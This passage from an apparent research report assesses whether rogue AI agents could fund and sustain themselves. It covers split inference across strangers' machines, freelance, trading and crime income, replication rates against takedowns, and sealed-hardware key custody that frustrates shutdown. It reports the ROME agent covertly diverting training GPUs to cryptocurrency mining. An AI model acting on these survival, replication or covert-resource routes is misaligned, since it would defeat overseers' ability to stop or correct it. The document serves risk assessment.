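A pipeline stops when any of its stages is missing. If eight home computers each run one stage and are each online 90% of the time, all eight are online together about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). With three machines for every stage, the pipeline can run about 99% of the time, but it needs 24 machines. Lin and Zhang caution that real failures are correlated, for example when a whole neighborhood loses power.

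When a machine leaves, the working memory for its layers is lost. The Petals client therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage, so that it can rebuild the memory on a replacement machine. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a small model with texts of 1,024 tokens. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, Petals produced 7.8 tokens a second, while a system that restarted from scratch after each failure produced 0.5. When one in 100 failed, Petals produced 2.2, and the other system didn't finish within an hour.

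This makes a volunteer network fairly robust to ordinary departures. It also means that if others held the same layers, shutting down one contributor's machine would slow an agent down but not stop it.

### False results and eavesdropping

A contributor who earns money per job can save electricity by running a smaller model than the customer ordered. The obvious check is to repeat the job on another machine, but that doubles the cost. BeeNet instead checks a sample and holds each contributor's earnings for seven days. Lin and Zhang show that cheating doesn't pay if

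**p × d × (B + E) ≥ g**

Here p is the chance that someone checks the job, d the chance that the check catches a cheat, B a deposit, E the contributor's unpaid earnings, and g the gain from cheating once. If cheating gains at most the payment for the job and checks catch 90% of cheats, checking each contributor 0.32 times a day is enough, with a safety margin. A contributor who does 2,000 jobs a day would have about one job in 6,300 checked.

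The checks must rarely accuse honest contributors, which is difficult because the same model can produce different text on different hardware. If contributors will accept losing 1% of their income to false accusations, the error rate can't exceed 0.9%. Above that rate, any checking frequent enough to deter cheats would also drive away honest contributors.

The calculation also assumes that a contributor who cheats gains only what it saves on computing. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that this fails if contributors can profit in other ways, such as by reselling prompts. An agent with a wallet is a much more tempting target, because a false answer could be an instruction to send its money to the contributor. At BeeNet's rate of 5.6 cents per million tokens, a contributor who does 2,000 jobs of 1,000 tokens a day has only about 78 cents in unpaid earnings after a week, and the threat of losing that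 won't protect an agent's $6,000 balance.

Splitting a model across machines also makes it harder to find which machine caused an error. Petals can compare checksums to confirm that the client and the next machine received the same activations, but a machine that sends the same wrong activations to both would pass. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes checking contributors' work with a verification method called TOPLOC. Prime Intellect could discard a bad solution, but an agent may act on a bad answer before the error is found.

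A contributor who runs a whole model can read the prompts even if the machines encrypt their connections, just as the owner of a rented server can. A contributor who runs part of a model may be able to reconstruct some of the text from the activations. When a Hacker News user asked how Mesh LLM handles privacy and deliberately corrupted activations, i386 replied that the project had no good answer to either yet and recommended a private network of trusted machines. A rogue agent can trust few machines other than sealed hardware or computers it controls.

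Defenders can also benefit from eavesdropping, but less than they could on a rented server, because each contributor to a large split model runs only some of its layers and may see little they can interpret.

### Who still has central control

Many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", as Allen and colleagues put it, and most peer-to-peer inference networks also depend on a central operator. BeeNet's operator assigns the jobs, runs the checks and keeps the accounts. It could refuse to serve a suspicious customer, no matter how many people own the GPUs. Lin and Zhang propose handing over these powers one at a time until several operators share a set of rules. They describe BeeNet as being at the first stage, in which outsiders supply only the computing.

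Networks without an operator still have shared services. Petals servers use a central health monitor to check whether other machines can reach them before announcing that they are online. Mesh LLM has no central server for requests, but the project runs two relays for machines that can't connect directly. The project also stores the layers of its split models on Hugging Face, as in Mesh LLM's *GLM-5.1-UD-Q3_K_S-layers*, so that each machine can download only the part it needs. If Hugging Face deleted these files, new machines would need another source.

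The developers also control the official software, and could release an update that adds a blocklist or limits anonymous users. Contributors could refuse the update or run a modified version, which is easier when the code is open. They have less reason to do this if they depend on the network's rewards, because whoever releases the payments can withhold them from machines that ignore the rules. An unpaid network can't enforce its rules this way, and its contributors lose no income if they leave.

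These parties can keep an agent off a public network more easily than they can keep it from using the software. Anyone with enough computers can run Petals or Mesh LLM as a private network with its own copy of the weights, and a capable agent could do the same on machines it rents.

### When splitting helps a rogue agent

The alternatives are a smaller model on one GPU, or the same large model on one server. This comparison assumes that every GPU rents for $1 an hour. A 13.5 GB model runs at up to 74 tokens a second on a GPU that can read 1,000 GB a second from its memory. On one server, the large model's eight stages in the example need 80 ms of computing per token, with almost no network delay.

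| Setup | Tokens per second | Rent per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model on one card | Up to 74 | $1 | About $4 |
| Large model on one eight-GPU server | About 12 | $8 | About $180 |
| Large model split across eight owners | About 2 | $8 | About $1,070 |

These figures are for one text at a time, and batching would reduce all the costs. An agent with $6,000 could buy about 1.6 billion tokens from the small model but only 5.6 million from the large split model. The large model would have to be far better at earning money to make up the difference.

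Speed also limits what an agent could do with a split model. If each step of a task takes 500 tokens, the model needs four minutes per step, or nearly seven hours for 100 steps. An agent could review documents at that pace, but it might not finish moving to a new host before an eviction deadline.

Splitting a model across strangers' computers helps most when a small model isn't good enough, no host will rent the agent a large server, no reseller will sell it a large model's output, and the work isn't urgent. If volunteers provided the computers for free, the agent would pay no rent, but it would compete with other users for a service that nobody has promised to keep running.

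Splitting a model across strangers' computers could also help an agent survive, since no single owner would hold the whole model. But if the agent's harness, notes and wallet keys were on only one machine, shutting it down would stop the agent, even if the model's layers were spread over 1,000 homes. The agent could copy these small files to other cheap servers whether or not its model was split. A second server running a smaller model would often be a simpler backup than a pipeline that needs eight strangers' computers at once.

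### Whether the agent needs decentralized training

Training changes a model's weights, so the machines have to share weight updates as well as activations. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* reports training a 32-billion-parameter model with contributors around the world, but most of them generated practice answers while separate machines updated the weights and sent out new copies.

A rogue agent doesn't need any of this, because an open-weight model comes already trained and the agent can change its behavior by editing its notes, instructions and tools. To adapt the model to a particular job, it could instead train a small set of extra parameters. Petals already supports this, keeping the extra parameters on the client's computer and leaving the shared weights unchanged.

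## Whether an agent can earn more than it costs

A rented GPU costs about $1 an hour by the earlier estimate, so an agent has to earn $24 a day to cover that expense alone. Many people earn that in an hour of remote work. It is much less clear that an agent can earn it without human help, because the most encouraging results come from simulations, tests that leave out some costs, or trials in which people did part of the work.

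### Paid remote work

The best evidence on freelance work comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the benchmark on which the agent Manus scored 2.5% in 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the company gathered 240 finished projects from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, ranging from architectural plans and animated advertisements to data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

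Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8% in mid-2026, while the next-best model scored 8.3%. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the score of either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

To turn a score into income, one has to multiply it by a price and subtract what the attempt cost:

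**expected profit per project = share accepted × price − cost of the attempt**

The median RLI project paid the human $200 and the mean was $632.60, because a few projects were expensive.

| Agent | Share accepted | Expected income from a $200 project | Expected income from a $632.60 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

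The last column assumes that an agent does equally well on expensive projects. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. An agent that spent it all every time would have lost about $50 on an average-priced project, but most projects finished below the limit. Fable 5.2 would cover its costs on $200 projects if it spent no more than $83 on each, which is no longer implausible.

A rogue agent would do worse than the table suggests, because the benchmark gives the agent its jobs, while a freelancer has to win them, and Scale Labs left out projects that involve dealing directly with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar point about RLI and two other tests, arguing that even high scores would not imply that AI could do whole jobs because the tasks are so self-contained. Their colleague Hong (2026) tried six models on the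 research group Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Every entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard also depends on a model whose developer keeps the weights secret, so an agent that earned its income with Fable 5.2 would need Anthropic, or a reseller that Anthropic supplies, to keep providing access to the model.

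An unsupervised agent also has trouble telling which of its work is good enough to hand in. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%, so at most about a third of the work that passed the judge would have satisfied a client. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a bathroom with an image generator, and catching this required opening the 3D model.

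### Running a small business

Models can now run a shop profitably in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, pays daily fees, and deals with dishonest suppliers and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

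In a version of a vending simulation with competing machines and simulated customers, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 a day, enough to rent one GPU with $7 left over, but Opus 5 could not run on one GPU even if Anthropic released the weights.

Agents running real shops have done worse. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. After these changes,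 weeks with a loss became rare.

The business was tiny, though. In a message, Claudius's AI manager put revenue for the quarter so far at $2,649, against a target of $15,000. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and made the purchases, and stepped in when Claudius was about to sign an illegal contract for onion futures. The customers were colleagues of the people running the experiment and eventually got tired of tricking Claudius. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked another machine into giving away its whole inventory, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

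Andon Labs later let agents run shops open to the public. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona got $21,000 and hired people to staff a café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and Mona had spent more than $16,000, some of it on set-up. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and far too many napkins, apparently because its earlier orders were no longer in the text the model could see.

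Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that by November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, not counting coffee or wages.

The San Francisco shop started with more money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that was unlikely. By September, Slashdot had relayed a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

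A rogue agent probably wouldn't open a café, so online businesses are a fairer test. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such test, which Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra lost the least, $89 on average, but made no sales.

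Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, rules that a rogue agent could ignore. But each business had a US bank account, a debit card and card processing, none of which a rogue agent could easily get. The trial is good evidence that leading models can't yet start a profitable business in a few days, but it was too short to show much about what they could do in a year.

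### Trading and issuing tokens

Trading suits an agent with a wallet because it requires no clients. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites several trading agents as possible sources of income but does not report their profits. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 ran a public contest, Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Over about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%. Together, the six models lost about 28% of the $60,000.

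The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, and newer models may trade better. Even so, an agent with a small balance would need very high returns. To cover $24 a day by trading $6,000, it would have to make 0.4% every day, or 146% a year without compounding. It would be trading against firms with faster connections and better data, and a single bad week could leave it unable to pay to keep running.

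An agent could also issue a token and hope that people buy it. The reported value of the tokens it keeps can be far more than the agent could get by selling them. Many new tokens trade through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two currencies and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds one million of the agent's tokens and $10,000, which makes the price one cent. If the agent has nine million more tokens, they are worth $90,000 at that price. If it sold them all to the pool, the pool would end up with ten million tokens and $1,000, so the agent would receive $9,000.

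Issuing a token can still pay better than honest work, and an agent that made $9,000 this way could rent a GPU for a year. Truth Terminal, an AI agent that became famous on social media, grew rich on paper mainly through a token that other people had created. Such income depends on public attention, which thousands of copies of an agent couldn't all attract.

### Mining, and what happened with ROME

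Cryptocurrency mining needs neither clients nor fame. A miner's computer performs calculations that help secure a blockchain, and the network pays out new coins in proportion to the work:

**daily income = (own computing rate ÷ network's computing rate) × coins issued per day × price of a coin**

If a network issues coins worth $10,000 a day and one graphics card does a ten-thousandth of the work, the card earns $1 a day. Its share falls when more miners join.

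Mining bitcoin on a GPU has long been unprofitable because of competition from specialized chips. Ethereum, which used to be the main source of income for GPU miners, stopped using mining in September 2022. Since then, a high-end gaming card has usually earned about a dollar a day or less from mining other coins. Running the card at 300 watts uses 72 cents of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An agent that paid $24 in rent to mine $1 of coins would lose $23.

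This gap between mining income and GPU rent is unlikely to close for long. If mining earned more than the rent, GPU owners would stop renting out their machines and mine for themselves until rents rose or mining became less profitable. An agent can therefore profit from mining only when someone else pays for the machine.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the best-known case of an AI agent mining cryptocurrency. The team was training ROME, an agent model with 30 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like mining.

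The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The engineers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the report, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the GPUs to mining. None of its tasks called for either. The team concluded that the behavior was a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely.

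How much the agent intended is disputed. The report gives no amount mined or wallet address and doesn't reproduce the episodes, so outsiders can't check the team's interpretation. The model may have worked out that more resources would help it, or it may have installed software that contained a miner or repeated commands it had learned from security exercises. Nothing in the report suggests that the model owned a wallet or spent any coins.

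At 4 bits per parameter, ROME's weights take up 15 GB and fit on one gaming card, so a model that an outsider could easily run was apparently able to start mining cryptocurrency. But it used Alibaba's GPUs, and would have lost money on rented ones.

### Crime

Criminal income is hard to measure because researchers can't responsibly let an agent steal. The closest substitute is a test on copies of real smart contracts. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which agents attacked simulated blockchains, so each theft could be valued without anyone losing money. Among contracts that human attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, the agents found attacks worth $4.6 million. This shows skill but is of little use for predicting future income, since the original thieves had already taken that money.

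In a more informative part of the study, the researchers pointed agents at 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's inference cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. That profit would have paid to rent one GPU for nine days.

The profit depends heavily on the cost of inference. The study also found that, over four generations, Claude models came to need about 70% fewer tokens for a successful attack. If GPT-5's bill had been 70% lower, the same two flaws would have yielded a profit of about $2,650. *EVMbench* (2026), a later test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, measured skill rather than income. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in about 72% of the test's attack tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5 half a year earlier.

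But a thief can profit from each flaw only once, and contract owners can run the same models first to find and fix flaws. If they do, then as a thief's costs fall, there will also be less money left to steal.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. An agent could do this without any developer's permission, but the test doesn't establish how much it could earn from the attacks. Crime still looks like the most plausible source of income for an agent, partly because victims, unlike customers, don't choose whom they deal with. But it also gives police, exchanges and token issuers a much stronger reason to look for the agent.

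### Breaking even on one rented GPU

Suppose an agent runs a 27-billion-parameter model on one rented card for $24 a day, and spends another $2 a day on a backup server, data and transaction fees. It breaks even when its expected revenue reaches $26 a day. Failed attempts use up time but add little to the bill, because the rent is the same whatever the card computes.

If the agent does $200 freelance projects and the platform keeps 10%, each accepted project brings in $180. One a week is enough. The number of projects it has to attempt depends on how often clients accept its work:

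| Share of work accepted | Attempts needed per week |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 |
| 15.8% | 6 or 7 |
| 41.3% | 2 or 3 |

The card is fast enough even for the first row, since forty attempts a week leave about four hours for each, and it can generate a million tokens in that time. But the agent would have to find forty clients a week and fail 39 of them, which no platform would tolerate for long. The shares in the other two rows come from models far too large to run on the card. So a small agent is limited more by the quality of its work than by the rent.

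The agent can't solve this problem by selling its model's raw output. A single stream of 74 tokens a second produces 6.4 million tokens a day, which would sell for 36 cents at BeeNet's price of 5.6 cents per million. The agent would have to produce 67 times as many tokens, by serving many customers at once, just to pay the rent.

### How fast savings turn into copies

A lineage that spends all its savings on copies can, as shown earlier, launch s ÷ D new ones per existing copy per day, where s is what each copy saves a day and D is the launch cost. At that rate the population grows exponentially, and

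**doubling time = ln 2 × D ÷ s**

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With D = $100 and s = $10, the population doubles every seven days, and one copy becomes a thousand in about ten weeks.

Shutdowns slow this down. The net growth rate is s ÷ D minus the takedown rate:

| Daily chance that a copy is shut down | Net growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Doubles in 7 days |
| 5% | 5% | Doubles in 14 days |
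| 8% | 2% | Doubles in 35 days |
| 10% | 0% | Growth stops |
| 15% | −5% | Halves in 14 days |

These figures are optimistic, because $100 covers less than four days of an agent's costs. A copy that gets paid about once a week would often run out of money before its first payment. A larger reserve from the parent makes each copy more likely to survive but slows replication. If the reserve raises D to $400, the population takes 28 days to double even without shutdowns, and a takedown rate of 2.5% a day is enough to stop its growth.

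Launch costs also include what the agent spends on failed orders and on accounts that providers reject. If one attempt in four produces a working copy and each attempt costs $100, D is again $400.

### Copies in the same market

The calculation so far assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first. But copies of one agent have the same skills and look for the same customers. Suppose there is work worth $3,600 a day that such an agent can do, and each copy can earn at most $36 a day. The first hundred copies save $10 each, as before. After that they have to share. The population stops growing at

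**N = R ÷ (c + D × λ_takedown)**

where R is the total income available per day and c is the daily cost of a copy. With R = $3,600, c = $26 and D = $100, it levels off at 138 copies if nobody shuts any down, and at 116 if the takedown rate is 5% a day.

Real markets for software agents aren't much larger. If rogue agents had earned all of the $20.3 million in possibly genuine x402 sales that Ling and colleagues counted, they could have rented about 3,000 GPUs for the 280 days of the study. With only the $188,000 in traceable sales, they could have rented 28.

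Copies of an agent could in theory agree not to undercut one another. In the vending competition that Vending Times describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Copies that shared a wallet would have less reason to break such an agreement, but they would still compete with other agents.

Agents also compete with the chatbots their customers can use themselves. A client who can get a translation from a chatbot for a few cents doesn't need to hire an anonymous agent that uses a similar model. This is already visible on freelance platforms. *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Upwork told investors early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median RLI project. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year. Generative AI and creative contracts grew by 90%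 in a year, but average income per contract fell by 13%.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, has more encouraging results, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both findings can be true, since AI projects can be larger than other projects while their average price falls. But clients are most likely to want to know who is responsible when a project is large.

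### Banned accounts and anonymous sellers

A freelance platform can close an account after too many complaints. If it does so after 20 projects, an agent with a 2.5% acceptance rate will have earned about $90 from the account, and an agent with a 41.3% rate will have earned almost $1,500. Bans therefore hurt weak agents much more, because these agents earn little from each account before they have to replace it. For an agent without a verified identity, opening the first account may be a bigger problem than bans.

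It is less certain that clients insist on an accountable person. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through almost 2.3 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the types of work most exposed to AI, while the hourly rate became more useful.

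This weakens the objection for cheap work, where a seller with no history can win on price. But those sellers have to accept low prices, and demand for these types of work fell by about 7%. For expensive work, Huxiu reports that people who take responsibility for complicated results have gained, and that nearly half of AI-related IT projects ask for an expert. An anonymous agent is therefore best placed to compete for the work that pays least.

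An agent can avoid the platforms by using permissionless payment systems such as x402, which lets it sell without an account. It then has to find buyers itself, and they have no way to get their money back if the work is bad.

### Narrow niches, falling costs and sponsors

The RLI results give some support to the reply that an agent needs only a narrow source of profit. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's chance of success isn't lower on projects that take humans longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. An agent that found well-paid work it could do this fast could make a good profit even if its average score were poor.

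An agent would struggle to keep a profitable niche, because companies using the same model would push the price down toward the cost of inference. A niche too small to interest a company might last and could support one agent, but if that agent kept copying itself, the copies would soon meet all the demand.

Inference also keeps getting cheaper. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that prices fell 20% from one version to the next, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Better models can also need fewer tokens for the same job. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at one setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, even though Opus 5.5's tokens are half the price.

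Cheaper inference helps an agent only if the prices it charges fall more slowly than its costs. The copy that earns $36 a day and costs $26 saves $10 a day, and the population doubles in about seven days. If GPU rent halves, the copy's costs drop to $14, its savings rise to $22, and the population doubles in about three days. But if competition also halves its income, to $18, it saves only $4 a day and the population takes 17 days to double. Falling costs are much more useful to an agent whose income doesn't depend on competitors' costs, such as one that steals or lives on gifts.

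The simplest way for an agent to cover its costs without earning anything is to have a sponsor. At $26 a day, one copy costs $9,490 a year, which an enthusiast, a criminal group or a few hundred admirers could afford. However, the number of sponsored agents would not grow exponentially. A donor who gives $260 a day can support only ten copies, and each shutdown adds the cost of a replacement.

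## Sealed hardware and the agents already running on it

If an agent runs on an ordinary rented machine, the host could steal its money, and the person who set up the agent often has a copy of its wallet keys too. Some developers therefore run agents in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of the processor, so that only the agent's own software can use its keys.

### How an agent gets keys that nobody else has

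*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six kinds of TEE. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits a large program such as an agent. Nvidia's H100 can extend the protection to the GPU, where the model runs.

The agent gets its keys in four steps:

1. The machine's owner loads the agent's software into the sealed area. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, which would come out differently if anyone had changed a single character.
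2. The software creates its private keys from random numbers inside the sealed area. The chip encrypts the area's memory, so the owner sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement and the agent's public key. This is remote attestation.
4. Anyone who wants to deal with the agent checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the measurement with that of the published source code.

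If both checks succeed, the agent's keys belong to that software, running on a genuine chip. Even the deployer can't extract them unless the software has a function that hands them over, which people who read the code could notice. If the code is secret, the measurement shows only that the software hasn't changed, not what it does.

The same method works for passwords. Nous Research describes an experiment in which software inside a TEE generated the password for a bot's social media account, and the developers gave up their own ability to reset it.

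Sealed hardware protects only what is inside it. Forough and colleagues point out that outside storage, websites and paid tools usually remain unprotected, and that no established system yet protects an agent from end to end.

### Reading, changing and stopping

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent the host from reading an agent's secrets or changing its software. The host can still stop the agent by cutting the power, disconnecting the network or deleting the agent's files, even without knowing what is in them.

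| Where the agent runs | Who can read its secrets | Who can change its software | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rented server | The host and the deployer | The host and the deployer | The host and the deployer |
| TEE that accepts the deployer's updates | The deployer, with an update that reveals them | The deployer | The host and the deployer |
| TEE that accepts no updates | Nobody, if the hardware works | Nobody, if the hardware works | The host |
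| TEEs on several hosts, with no updates | Anyone who breaks the protection at one host | Nobody, if the hardware works | All the hosts together, or a supplier they share |

If only one chip holds the keys, the agent loses its money when that machine breaks. A backup copy therefore needs the same keys, and a key management service can provide them to any machine that proves by attestation that it is running the right software. One developer describes such a service in *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), an interview study by Hu, Liu and Rong of people who build these agents. One person, several people signing together, or token holders by vote can govern the service, and whoever governs it can decide which software gets the keys.

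Backups make an agent much harder to stop. Suppose it has copies on three hosts, each with a 5% chance per day of shutting its copy down, and it replaces a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all three on any given day is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. This assumes that the hosts act independently, which they wouldn't if an investigator contacted all three.

But backups also make secrets easier to steal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that every additional operator with access to a secret is another place where it can leak. A thief who gets the keys from any one host can empty the wallet. If each host has a 2% chance per year of leaking them, the chance that at least one of ten hosts does so in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

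### Suppliers the agent still has to trust

Attestation depends on the chip maker, whose certificates distinguish a genuine chip from an imitation. Research in September and October 2025 described two related attacks that let someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment obtain signing keys and forge attestations that passed the standard checks. On one blockchain's test network, a forged attestation was enough to obtain the network's shared secret. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind, and a software update can't repair the affected chips.

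This matters most on marketplaces where strangers rent out their own machines, since every owner has physical access. One of the research teams recommended that networks restrict who can add trusted machines. The attack is much harder in a guarded data center, so an agent's keys are safest with a large data-center company. Such companies are also the hosts most likely to identify their customers and act on complaints.

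A remote customer can't always tell where a sealed machine is. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an attestation from one of Google's sealed virtual machines shows that the chip is genuine and the firmware is as expected, but doesn't prove that the machine is in a Google building. Intel has published a scheme that would let data-center operators sign for the machines they control. A government could also compromise secrecy by ordering an operator to record the data entering and leaving a sealed machine. The post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of their chips. If so, a government that obtained both the keys and the operator's cooperation could bypass the protection entirely.

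An agent also depends on whoever can update its software. A deployer who keeps that power can shut the agent down or take its money. If nobody can update the software, an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it for as long as the agent runs.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that many agents run only a small coordinating program on their own host and buy the model's output from an outside company. A TEE around the coordinating program doesn't stop that company from refusing the agent's requests. The agent could instead run an open-weight model on a sealed GPU, but that requires a data-center processor such as the H100, which costs more to rent than the gaming card in the earlier budget.

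### Truth Terminal and its human treasurer

Truth Terminal, which some consider the first AI millionaire, started posting on X in June 2024. Its creator is Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he built it on an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, and gave it limited autonomy to post.

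That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, apparently to help fund Ayrey's project, according to the reporter Helm. Fans then launched GOAT, a token inspired by the bot's posts, and its total market value briefly reached $1 billion.

Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal managed its own wallet, but in a statement quoted in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said that he managed it. He said that the bot wrote all its own posts and that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity. As the person running the bot, he could presumably also have switched it off.

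Much of the bot's wealth was in donated tokens that were hard to sell. CryptoRank reports that people had given it more than 500 kinds of meme token, worth $43 million on paper, and that selling them would have more or less killed the projects behind them. A human could still negotiate some sales. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of one token privately, on condition that they be "held responsibly".

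Truth Terminal is good evidence that a bot can attract money from strangers. It doesn't show that a bot can manage without a person, because Ayrey controlled the money throughout and planned to hand it to other people rather than to the bot.

### Spore.fun and its five generations

Spore.fun came much closer to the idea of an agent with its own keys. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network of sealed machines, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued a token, kept its wallet keys and social media password in a TEE, and used its own treasury to pay Phala for computing. An agent whose tokens reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how often they posted. Agents that didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, had to shut themselves down.

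Phala advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention". For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts by the original agent between January and April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the blockchain and interviewed core developers twice.

Payment and reproduction worked as designed, but the population soon stopped growing:

| Generation | Number of agents | Average offspring per agent |
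|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A lineage grows only while each agent has more than one successor on average, and Spore.fun fell below that level in the third generation. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent was still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. At the earlier example's cost of $26 a day, the wallet balance would last 12 years if the agent could convert all of it into dollars at face value.

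The money came mainly from people speculating on the tokens. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that the tokens of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost immediately. This income is weak evidence of whether the agents could have sold useful work.

The agents also needed human help. Traders known as snipers ruined the first round of launches by watching for new tokens and buying up the initial supply before anyone else could. The developers responded by spreading the next launches over seven candidate tokens, and later by having agents abandon any launch that looked suspicious. Without these changes, the lineage might have ended sooner.

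Outsiders could influence the agents without breaking into the TEE. The agents stored the replies they received on X and drew on them when writing new posts, so trolls repeated an insult until an agent began to echo it. A developer told Hu and colleagues that people had flooded an agent's feed with posts about a token until it acted as if it owned the token. An attacker who could do that might also convince an agent to make a payment, which the TEE would sign as usual.

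Adam and Eve had identical code, but their posts came to express opposite views. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their offspring's design, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' stored memories and to chance, not to conscious intent. Inspecting the shared code is therefore not enough to predict what copies of an agent will do.

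Several people and companies could have stopped the agents. The developers had a kill switch, and one of them said the TEE server stopped running an agent if its token's market value fell for two weeks. X required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend bots it considered manipulative. An agent banned from X could have kept its wallet but would have lost the audience that bought its token.

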